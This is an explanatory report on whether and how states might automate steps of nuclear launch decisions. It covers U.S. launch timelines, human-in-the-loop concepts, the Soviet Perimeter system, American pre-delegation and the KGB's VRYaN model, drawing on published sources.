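# Removing humans from nuclear decisions to gain speed: which steps are most likely to be automated

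## What are the steps of a nuclear decision, and how long does each take?

Nuclear command and control is the system a state uses to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons and to carry out that decision. Sensors scan for missiles, officers assess the sensor data, a leader chooses a response, and crews in silos, submarines and aircraft act on the order. The decision loop is the whole sequence, from detecting a possible attack to carrying out or withholding a nuclear strike. A step is a stage of the loop at which a person must currently act before the process can continue.

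In the late 1950s the United States connected its early-warning systems to its air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks, and software has done part of the warning work ever since. Newer software can also take on tasks that used to require a person's judgement, such as telling a real missile from a false track or comparing courses of action. A state might therefore deliberately replace a person with a machine at one of these steps, partly to gain speed. How much time it could save depends on how long each step takes now.

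This section uses U.S. procedures as the model because they are the best documented. Other nuclear-armed states have different forces, warning systems and reasons to hurry.

### Command, and the systems that serve it

In the United States, only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, this rule dates from a 1948 National Security Council decision, and the Pentagon restated it in 2024. The president may ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes in its paper on launch authority that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

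Exercising this authority requires nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, command posts and procedures that serve the decision loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a budget forecast of $154 billion to maintain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, complains that people often treat command and NC3 as the same thing. The distinction matters for automation because a state can replace many of the computers in its NC3 without changing the president's authority, whereas a machine that chose whether to retaliate would take over command itself.

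NC3 must meet a standard that *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These demands conflict. Requiring an officer to confirm a launch helps prevent an accidental or unauthorized one, but it could also stop a valid order from being carried out, since the officer could die, lose contact or refuse.

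### From the first signal to the launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the United States' silo-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, calls him the most persistent and well-informed critic in the debate over keeping those missiles ready for instant launch. The timetable is his own reconstruction of a single scenario, in which Russia fires at the United States and the president decides to fire back before the warheads land. It counts time from the Russian launch.

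Within a minute, an American infrared satellite automatically detects the heat of the rocket's exhaust and sends the data to several warning centres at once. People first become involved in the next step, assessment, when teams study the data at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which controls the nuclear forces. The teams have until the fourth minute to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America.

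The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the warning work more finely. Surveillance collects the sensor data, and correlation combines it with other intelligence. In the warning step, officers check whether the information is valid by watching automated displays and then holding voice conferences with the people at the sensor sites. Assessment is an estimate of how likely it is that an attack is in progress, and for an attack on North America it rests partly on the personal judgement of NORAD's commander. The system also looks for two sources that work on different physical principles, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, because a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other in the same way. This practice is called dual phenomenology. In Blair's timetable, however, the radars pick up the missiles only between the tenth and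 the fifteenth minute, so the report at minute four has to rest on satellites.

If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial the senior advisers into an emergency conference, which takes until about minute nine. Blair adds that some advisers have failed to join in time, both in real events and in exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

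STRATCOM's commander then has roughly one minute to describe the threat, present the response options with their consequences (mainly how many civilians would die in Russia) and recommend one. The options are already written down. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, "time permitting", according to the Congressional Research Service, ask STRATCOM for an alternative, but a one-minute briefing leaves little time for that.

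The president deliberates from minute ten to minute seventeen, while the radars confirm the attack and computers refine their predictions of where the warheads will fall. To give the order, he calls the Pentagon's war room and proves his identity with codes from a card he is supposed to carry at all times. That takes half a minute. Staff in the war room then write and transmit the launch order, which is about half the length of a tweet and contains the launch time, the chosen option, the unlock codes and a second set of codes that crews use to check the order is genuine.

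Missile crews check those codes against their own, aim the missiles according to the chosen plan, unlock them and send the launch signals. This takes about two minutes, and the silo missiles launch over the next five minutes. Nobody can call them back if the alarm turns out to be false. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* includes this point in its account of what a new president learns at the first nuclear briefing.

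The table shows Blair's figures for how many minutes each step takes. The last column is an unofficial calculation that applies the same step times to a missile from a nearby submarine that lands after fifteen minutes, which leaves the president no time to think.

| Step | Who acts | Minutes after an ICBM launch (Blair) | Time taken | Submarine missile, no deliberation (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
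| Detection | Infrared satellite, automatically | 0–1 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Assessment | NORAD and STRATCOM warning teams | 1–4 | 3 | 1–4 |
| Conference | Duty officers, president, advisers within reach | 4–9 | 5 | 4–9 |
| Presentation of options | STRATCOM commander | 9–10 | 1 | 9–10 |
| Decision | President | 10–17 | 7 | none |
| Authentication | President and Pentagon war room | 17–17.5 | 0.5 | 10–10.5 |
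| Transmission | Pentagon war room | 18–20 | 2 | 11–13 |
| Action by crews | Missile crews | 20–22 | 2 | 13–15 |
| Missiles leave silos | Automatic sequence | 22–27 | 5 | 15–20 |
| Enemy warheads land | | 27–30 | | from about 15 |

The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, which is roughly consistent with Blair's figures. Lewis allows two or three minutes at best. Part of the gap between Blair and Lewis may come from what each counts. Blair's seven minutes overlap with the radar confirmation. A president who waits for that confirmation before deliberating may not start until minute fifteen, which leaves two minutes, close to Lewis's figure.

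### Missiles from close by

Missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in about half the thirty-minute flight time, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also gives fifteen minutes. According to the article, the protocol in theory leaves enough time to detect the attack, hold the conference, brief the president and get an order to the crews before the warheads arrive.

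At Blair's pace, that is true only of the long flight. On the short one, even with no deliberation, the crews would send their launch signals at minute fifteen, just as the first warhead landed, and emptying the silos would take another five minutes. The real sequence might run faster, because a shorter trajectory may bring the missile into radar view sooner, and in a crisis the advisers may already be on the line. Even so, giving the president any time to deliberate would require cutting several minutes from the steps before and after the decision.

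Blair briefly mentions a worse case, in which stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their entire flight. Faster assessment would not help against missiles that had not been detected.

### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

These minutes matter so much only to a state that wants to fire before the attack arrives. Launch on warning means launching in response to sensor reports, before any warhead has exploded. Lewis calls this "Launch Under Attack", the name of the American policy. Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have exploded before deciding whether to retaliate. A state can wait if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

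Blair's timetable shows that the rush is for America's silo missiles, which stand in known, fixed places. They are launched by minute 27, around the time the first Russian warheads land. The submarines begin to fire only at minute 35 to 40, after warheads have exploded on American soil, and bombers based in the United States reach their firing points eight to twelve hours into the war.

Speed also helps protect the command system, and this argument for it is harder to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service treats damage to command and control as a more important worry than the loss of the weapons. A decapitation attack aims to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order retaliation. Submarines hidden in the ocean are of little use to a country if nobody is left to send them an order or the order cannot reach them.

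The argument over launch on warning is decades old. The National Security Archive records that the science adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders today argue that an adversary is less likely to strike if the president can retaliate either promptly or later, and that no president would treat ambiguous signals as an all-out attack. Critics reply that warning systems have produced false alarms, and that a president without a prompt option would have to wait for better information. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) wanted the United States to give up launch on warning and build a command system that could still order retaliation after an attack.

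Blair's remedy affects what a state would want automation to do. Saving seconds in the assessment helps a state that relies on launch on warning, but it does little for a state that plans to ride out an attack. That state may still want machines to keep its communications working after the attack.

Many nuclear decisions would have no such deadline. Shanahan points out that leaders might have days or weeks. A president who was considering using nuclear weapons first, or who faced a slowly worsening war in Europe or Asia, could consult allies, ask for new plans and change his mind. The table describes the situation with the least time, where the argument for removing people to gain speed is strongest.

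### What hypersonic gliders change

Discussions of shrinking decision time often mention hypersonic gliders. A rocket lifts the glider as it would an ordinary warhead, and the glider then separates and steers through the upper atmosphere towards its target. The name suggests that the weapon arrives sooner. Cortino and Murphy refer to "reduced flight times" and say that a weapon such as Russia's Avangard would greatly reduce the time for a decision.

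Hypersonic gliders do not appear to be faster than ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds that a glider would travel no faster than a ballistic warhead. A modelling study described in the South China Morning Post's *Are hypersonic missiles a game changer?* found that gliders were slower than ballistic missiles over intercontinental distances. Gliders would arrive hours sooner than aircraft and subsonic cruise missiles, but the thirty-minute limit was never based on those slower weapons.

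Late detection is the better argument. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) concedes that gliders are not much faster than ICBMs, but argues that they get much closer to their targets before anyone sees them, which leaves less than ten minutes for a decision. This is plausible for ground radars, because a glider flies low and can steer around them, but doubtful for satellites. The Congressional Research Service expects the United States to detect the rocket's launch, as it would for any ballistic missile. According to the modelling study, air friction also makes the glider hot enough for infrared satellites to see during most of its flight.

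So the first alarm would probably come on time, at least in a country with good satellites, but the radar sighting that confirms it and the prediction of where the weapon will fall would come late. Computers can work out an ordinary warhead's path early. A glider can turn, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that observers could not predict its route. On Blair's timetable, the president would still hear of the launch within minutes, but the confirmation he now gets by minute fifteen might come much later, and he might not know whether the weapon was heading for a missile field or for Washington. He could decide on evidence from one kind of sensor, or wait and have less time to decide. Gliders therefore reduce certainty more than they shorten the flight. The single-digit figure fits a state that depends on radar, or a leader who insists on two kinds of sensor.

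Faster software could update a glider's predicted path more often, but it could not detect a turn before the glider made it. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* gives a different reason why a state might want gliders, which has little to do with surprise. They fly below the altitude at which long-range missile defences usually work.

### What it means to keep a human in the loop

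Discussions of automation classify systems by the role they leave for a person. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before acting. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no one can intervene.

Today, staff in the war room check who is calling, write the launch order and send it, so people are in the loop. If a system sent the order automatically after thirty seconds unless an officer pressed a button to stop it, the officer would be on the loop. Without the button, or with a delay of a hundredth of a second, the officer would be out of the loop. Keeping the officer on the loop therefore depends on the length of the delay, which somebody will always want to shorten because other steps in the decision also need the time.

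The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify which step involves a person, and one person at one step is enough to make it true of the whole sequence. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This includes assessment, which informs the decision, and transmission, which executes it, as well as the president's own choice. But the review leaves open which actions count as critical. Cortino and Murphy report that the United States complained in 2024, in a response for a United Nations report on autonomous weapons, that the phrase obscures the fact that many weapons already in common use depend little on people.

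The word "machine" also covers both ordinary automation and machine learning. Ordinary automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as raising the alarm if a heat source is bright enough and moves fast enough. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call a system deterministic when the same input always produces the same output, and they note that security planners have preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts itself to a large body of data until it recognises the patterns in it. The more powerful versions pass the data through many layers of computation, and even their designers may struggle to explain a particular result.

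According to Mishra and Reiner, missile-warning systems use rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, likewise calls existing early-warning systems semi-automated, with people interpreting the incoming data. Machine-learning systems are beginning to supplement them. NORAD has used one, called Pathfinder, to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Other parts of NC3 are old, and until 2019 the system for sending a president's launch order relied on eight-inch floppy disks, according to the Vox article *When it comes to nukes and AI*.

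Mishra and Reiner, like many writers, use "narrow AI" to cover both rule-based and machine-learning systems. This helps explain why some people say AI has been part of nuclear systems for decades while others warn that it is about to enter them. The difference matters because removing a person from a nuclear decision does not require machine learning. A timer and a switch would be enough, and Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system of the Cold War, used nothing like today's AI. Machine learning widens the range of steps that a machine could plausibly perform competently.

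People can also lose control without anyone deciding that they should, when they formally approve a step but lack the time, information or independence to judge it. Shanahan worries about this nominal control more than about a machine with launch authority, which he considers easy enough to prohibit. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which he expects to get worse under stress and time pressure. Another is that leaders may not know a machine was involved. An AI system in an intelligence office far from NC3 could shape a report that then shapes a briefing, and the president would hear only the briefing.

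Deliberately removing humans leaves evidence, because somebody has to write a requirement, pay for a system and change a procedure, but human control can become nominal without any change in procedure. The American decision loop already comes close to this in places, without any AI. A president who has one minute to hear the options, from a book he may hardly have looked at before, has full authority but very little basis for using it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

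### Who gets the minutes that a machine saves?

Suppose a state has fifteen minutes between the first signal and the last moment at which an order would still be useful. If assessment takes four minutes and transmission takes another four, the leader has seven minutes to decide.

Now suppose machines halve the time for assessment and for transmission, to two minutes each. This saves four minutes, so the leader has eleven minutes to decide instead of seven. If the state instead keeps the slower machinery and removes the leader, it saves the seven minutes of deliberation. If it does both, the state can launch its weapons after four minutes, eleven sooner than before.

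| Arrangement (illustration) | Assessment | Leader | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| Faster machines, leader uses the time | 2 | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| Leader removed, old machines | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Leader removed, faster machines | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If only eight minutes are available, the old machinery uses all of them and leaves the leader no time to decide. The faster machinery takes four minutes, which leaves the leader four and allows a person to take part in the decision. If only five minutes are available, the faster machinery leaves the leader one, and the state has to ask whether one minute for approval is more than nominal control.

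The example understates how long a human decision takes, because it counts only the time for thinking. In Blair's timetable the president must also be reached, briefed and identified, and the period from minute 4 to minute 17.5 is largely due to the need to consult the president. A machine that made the decision could save most of those thirteen and a half minutes. Against an ICBM attack, though, this would only give a wider margin to silo missiles that mostly escape anyway, since they already leave before or just as the first warheads land. The time saved could decide the outcome only when the warning is much shorter, as with a submarine close to the coast, and a state can shorten the other steps first.

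Saving time elsewhere in the process does not automatically give the leader longer to decide. STRATCOM told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". That could mean speeding up the work around the president so that he has longer to think, or it could mean that he should decide sooner. The same software would serve either purpose. The result depends on the procedures for when officers call the president and what they tell him about the deadline.

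It also matters which step is shortened. Halving the assessment at the start would bring the president to the telephone earlier, but he would have only satellite evidence during the extra time, because the radars would still detect the missile only when it came into view. Halving the transmission at the end would let him decide later, giving him more time after the radar data arrived. If the savings in the example applied to Blair's timetable, the president would gain two minutes of each kind, and his time after a late radar confirmation would rise from two minutes to four.

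## Have states taken people out of the loop before?

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both arranged for nuclear retaliation to go ahead without the national leader. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic command system often called the Dead Hand. The United States relied mainly on pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, also ran VRYaN, a computer model meant to warn when an American first strike was becoming likely.

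Declassified documents support much of the American story, but most of the evidence about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and designers who spoke years later. They contradict each other on the most important point, which is whether a machine could ever order a launch by itself.

### The fear behind Perimeter

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They planned to ride out an attack and then retaliate. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders that could give its leaders time to decide. The plan depended on somebody still being able to order the surviving missiles to launch.

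*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's review of American intelligence from the period, concluded that probably no more than three Soviet political leaders could authorise a launch. If they failed to act, the missiles would stay in their silos. Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page about his book *The Dead Hand*, that Soviet leaders from Brezhnev onwards feared American missiles could kill them within minutes.

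The leaders were also old and ill. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. The Board thought that Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, may have been hinting in public that the military should hold some authority in advance. A general recalled that in a 1972 exercise, Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

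Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, dates the design of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system to the 1970s, before NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, an American missile, in West Germany in late 1983. The Pershing II therefore did not start the project, but it may have made the project more urgent, because by Soviet calculations it cut Moscow's warning to about eight minutes. The Board notes that the missile could not have reached Moscow from West Germany, but that Warsaw Pact sources overestimated its range.

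### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. In a crisis, the leaders could send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later launch order. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to give that order itself if certain conditions were met. The preliminary command did not launch anything, so Podvig thinks the leaders would not have needed overwhelming evidence to send it. In Blair's account, the command came from the General Staff and contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles.

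Once activated, the system watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using sensors for light, ground tremors and radiation, and monitored the communication links to the General Staff. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the sensors registered an explosion but the links still worked, and perhaps fifteen minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone who could order retaliation was still alive. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. The IEEE Spectrum article draws this account from a *Wired* article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), for which a main source was Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter.

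The order then had to reach the missiles even though cables, radio stations and headquarters might have been destroyed. For this the Soviets used command rockets, which carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. Blair describes a buried antenna sending the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for about thirty minutes, broadcasting launch signals directly to the missiles. The missiles, including those on trucks, would then launch automatically, without their crews doing anything.

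On 13 November 1984 the General Staff rehearsed the sequence. It activated a radio station near Moscow from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches forty minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), after Yarynich was assigned to fix its faults.

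### Could the machine order a launch by itself?

The accounts agree that the command rockets existed but disagree about what could launch them. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, explains that the rockets had both an automatic and a manual trigger, and that "Dead Hand" was the name of only the automatic one. Some of the confusion in later accounts probably comes from using that name for the rockets as well.

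Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile institute, said in a 1993 interview that he and his subordinates designed the automatic trigger. The interview was for Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. Surikov's director approved the design, as did the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry. Marshal Akhromeyev then rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, and it was never built. Hines, who conducted the interview, dates the rejection to after September 1984, when Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff, so it would have come around the time of the test or later.

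Other witnesses disagree. General Andrian Danilevich told the same study that the Soviets had explored such systems but abandoned them as too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed, to be switched on only in a crisis. Podvig relies partly on Soviet documents, which show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a period of threat, while telling the adversary that they had done so. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and Podvig concludes that the command system never operated this way.

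On balance, the evidence suggests that the fully automatic design was rejected. Surikov had no obvious reason to claim that his superiors had turned down his own design, though Hines wrote up the conversation from notes. The witnesses who remembered an automatic system may have been thinking of Perimeter as deployed, which was mostly automatic and was also meant to be activated only in a crisis.

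It is less clear how much freedom the officers in the bunker had. In Blair's account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. In the account that came from Yarynich, the team had the authority to launch. Both accounts could describe the same people doing the same job, differing only in whether they were allowed to refuse. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much autonomy they had. They would have had little basis for refusing, because they would have been cut off from their superiors and dependent on sensors for news of the outside world. Their control may therefore have been nominal, even though they were in the loop.

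### The American answer

The United States gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons instead of building an automatic trigger. President Eisenhower began with air defence in the mid-1950s, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes how American war plans relied on thousands of nuclear weapons to stop Soviet bombers. Eisenhower then extended the principle to retaliation. In May 1957 he approved guidelines that, according to Burr, became the basis for more detailed instructions he approved in late 1959. The public had no documentary proof of this predelegation until the Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

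If an enemy attacked American territory and nobody could reach the president, commanders including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command could order a nuclear response. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the commander had to know that a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred", authenticate this through procedures the president had approved, and be unable to contact the Joint Chiefs. The State Department's published edition omits the next words, which presumably state what he could then do.

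The response was also limited. A draft from February 1957, published by The President and the Bomb as *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, restricted commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the commander to warn his bomber crews and other manned forces, which could be recalled after launch while missiles could not, that they might be called back before they reached their targets.

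Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept Eisenhower's arrangements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Blair says versions of them lasted until at least the mid-1980s, under Reagan. He considers pre-delegation the American counterpart of the doomsday machine, relying less on "technical gadgetry" and more on spreading the authority to launch. He adds that the American military held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, so it could physically have launched one without the president.

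Some equipment was still necessary, because a commander with authority needs to stay alive and in contact with the forces. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command always kept a command aircraft, called Looking Glass, in the air with a general on board. From the late 1960s, crews on such aircraft could launch silo missiles by radio if the launch officers on the ground were dead or cut off. The United States also had communication rockets, similar to the Soviet command rockets, that would have broadcast a recorded order from space. American crews would still have had to carry out the order to launch, whereas the Soviet signal fired the missiles directly.

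Pre-delegation was also dangerous because a commander might lose contact with Washington for some ordinary reason while receiving false reports of an explosion. The instructions left him to distinguish this from a real attack. He could at least doubt the reports, telephone someone else or wait, which an automatic trigger could do only if its designers had anticipated the problem.

### VRYaN and the war scare

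VRYaN was an early form of decision support, which is software that summarises information or predicts outcomes for a human decision-maker. It did not replace anyone in the launch sequence. The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s because assessing the balance of power with the United States had become difficult. According to the Advisory Board, about 200 employees fed it data, and its database held tens of thousands of weighted military, political and economic items.

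The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which it fixed at 100. Its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, with a comfortable margin at 70. They treated 40 as the critical threshold. Below it, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

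This method was flawed because the score measured relative strength, not American intentions. KGB analysts treated it as a warning of attack only because they assumed that the United States might strike if it gained decisive superiority. The items reportedly reflected the factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War, and the inputs included the state budget, the labour pool and currency reserves. These might help to predict who would win a long industrial war, but they are poor evidence of whether an American president is planning a nuclear attack. A stagnating Soviet economy could push the score towards the danger line even if American intentions had not changed.

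From 1981 the KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. A CIA study (1997) calls this collection programme RYAN, and writers often use the two names interchangeably. The orders determined which evidence Moscow received. Some officers thought the KGB's list of requirements was rushed and badly drawn up, and many of its America specialists doubted the director's views. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain, said that his station's replies reinforced the fears in Moscow. Officers told to report signs of an attack will find some, and nobody had asked these officers to report signs of peace as carefully.

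In November 1983, about six weeks after a false alarm in the Soviet satellite warning system, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. American analysts disagreed for years about what the alert meant. A CIA paper from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, argued that Moscow was exaggerating the danger and did not expect a war soon. The Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the Soviet fear was genuine. According to the CIA's 1997 study, that conclusion was closer to the truth than the theory that the fear was propaganda.

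VRYaN's part in the scare is harder to establish. The Board found no evidence that the model was connected to military plans, or that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had prepared any response to a low score. It could not tell how far the monthly results influenced the leaders. The CIA judged only that the model "may have contributed" to the fear. The Board did suspect that the leaders trusted the model too much, which would be an early case of automation bias. Its reasons were that almost all of them had trained as engineers and that the model appeared to turn a confusing question into a scientific measurement.

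Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, learned of the Soviet alert and recommended that American forces not raise their own. The Board calls this a lucky decision because he did not know how seriously the Soviets were taking the exercise. A system programmed to match one alert with another would have raised the tension while Soviet forces were already on alert.

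### Speed, or survival of the order?

Perimeter was slow. It could be triggered only after warheads had exploded, it might wait up to an hour, and its command rockets broadcast for half an hour. The American instructions for retaliation also applied only after an attack had happened. Both arrangements were meant to ensure that somebody could still order retaliation after a decapitation attack, and neither would have helped a state launch its missiles before the enemy's arrived.

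Speed mattered indirectly. A leader who believes an attack would destroy his ability to retaliate has a strong reason to launch on the first alarm, or even before it. Surikov claimed that the Soviet Union planned to strike first in a crisis because well-informed officials did not trust their forces to survive an attack. Podvig disagrees and says the forces' only mission was retaliation. In either case, a reliable second strike makes waiting less dangerous. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the *Wired* article's claim that this was Perimeter's purpose. One of the Russians interviewed said the system was meant "to cool down all these hotheads".

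Yarynich had worked on Perimeter and had reason to describe it favourably, but its secrecy gives his claim some support. In 1990, five years after Perimeter entered service, the Advisory Board still reported no evidence that launch authority had passed to the General Staff or to the missile commanders. Because a retaliation system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, Perimeter could hardly have deterred American leaders during those years, though it could have reassured Soviet ones.

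Air defence is the clearest exception. Eisenhower delegated authority there largely for speed, though still to human commanders, because a commander with a nuclear anti-aircraft missile might have had no time to call the president as a bomber approached.

The table compares who would have acted at each step. The middle column describes the design that Akhromeyev reportedly rejected.

| Step | Perimeter as deployed | Fully automatic version | American pre-delegation |
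|---|---|---|---|
| Giving authority in advance | Soviet leaders, during a crisis | Soviet leaders, during a crisis | President, in standing instructions |
| Confirming an attack | Sensors | Sensors | Commanders, by set procedures |
| Finding that leaders are out of reach | Monitored links | Monitored links | Commanders |
| Ordering retaliation | Officers in a bunker | Machine | Commanders |
| Passing on the order | Command rockets | Command rockets | Staff, aircraft and rockets |
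| Launching missiles | Radio signal, without crews | Radio signal, without crews | Launch crews |

If a surprise attack had killed the Soviet leaders before they sent the preliminary command, Perimeter would have stayed off. The leaders accepted this weakness so that they could make the first decision themselves. The American standing instructions avoided this problem, but they meant that commanders held their authority every day, even when there was no crisis.

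The two states probably chose differently because they trusted their officers to different degrees. Soviet control over nuclear weapons had been centralised from the start. The General Staff held back codes so that lower ranks could not launch without permission, and designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Giving generals standing authority would have undermined this central control. A machine that released authority only after explosions and a loss of contact let the leaders prepare for their own deaths without giving anyone else much power while the leaders were alive.

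Soviet leaders were willing to automate passing on the launch order and firing the missiles. By then someone had already decided to launch, and a crew could only add delay or refuse. The leaders seem to have left the decision itself to people because they did not trust the sensors with it. Danilevich objected that the machine was unreliable, and that objection weakens as machines improve.

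## What would a state gain by removing people on purpose?

Perimeter and American pre-delegation both kept retaliation possible after the leaders were dead or out of reach. A government might take people out of the decision loop for four other reasons: to launch before an attack arrives, to make a threat that its enemies would otherwise ignore, to stop relying on officers who could refuse an order or fire without one, or to get ahead of a rival that seems about to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect most leaders to be reluctant to automate nuclear use. But they think it could look rational to a state that fears decapitation, expects a very fast conventional defeat, or is already losing a war.

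### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver, who wrote in the early 1990s about civilian control of American nuclear weapons, treated the always/never standard as a dilemma, because measures that help weapons work when ordered usually make it harder to prevent a launch without an order. A government that stores its warheads away from its missiles faces little risk of a launch by a rogue crew, but it may lose the warheads to an attack before anyone can fit them.

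Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, distinguishes three ways states could come to use nuclear weapons. In deliberate escalation, a state fires because doing so serves its strategy. Inadvertent escalation arises from a conventional war, for example when one side mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. In accidental use, nobody chose to fire. A weak "always", the assurance that weapons will fire when ordered, invites deliberate escalation because an enemy may think it can strike and escape retaliation. A weak "never", the assurance that weapons won't fire without a valid order, makes accidents more likely.

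Automation also changes how a leader orders a launch. When people carry out every step, he gives the order on the day. Automated retaliation requires him to order in advance that the system launch if the sensors report certain conditions and nobody intervenes. If the sensors are wrong, the system can carry out that order correctly and still start a war nobody wanted. In this section, a false launch means any launch the leader would not have ordered had he known the facts.

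### Beating the clock

Speed is the most obvious gain, but on Blair's timetable, removing the leader could decide the outcome only when warning is very short, such as when a submarine fires a missile from close to the coast. Removing the leader achieves nothing if the attack arrives before even a machine could respond.

Automating a launch to save time raises the risk of launching by mistake, because evidence of an attack improves as the minutes pass and the machine would act on it earlier. Perimeter waited for signs of a nuclear explosion, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A machine that has to launch before the warheads land can't wait for those signs. It would have to act on a satellite's detection of hot missile exhaust, perhaps supported by a radar track.

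### Surviving decapitation

A state that fears decapitation can set an automated system to act only after it detects nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did. But nuclear missiles are no longer the only threat to its command system. The *Texas National Security Review* article *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a state might use non-nuclear means to paralyse or limit an enemy's retaliation, which could create a reason to strike first.

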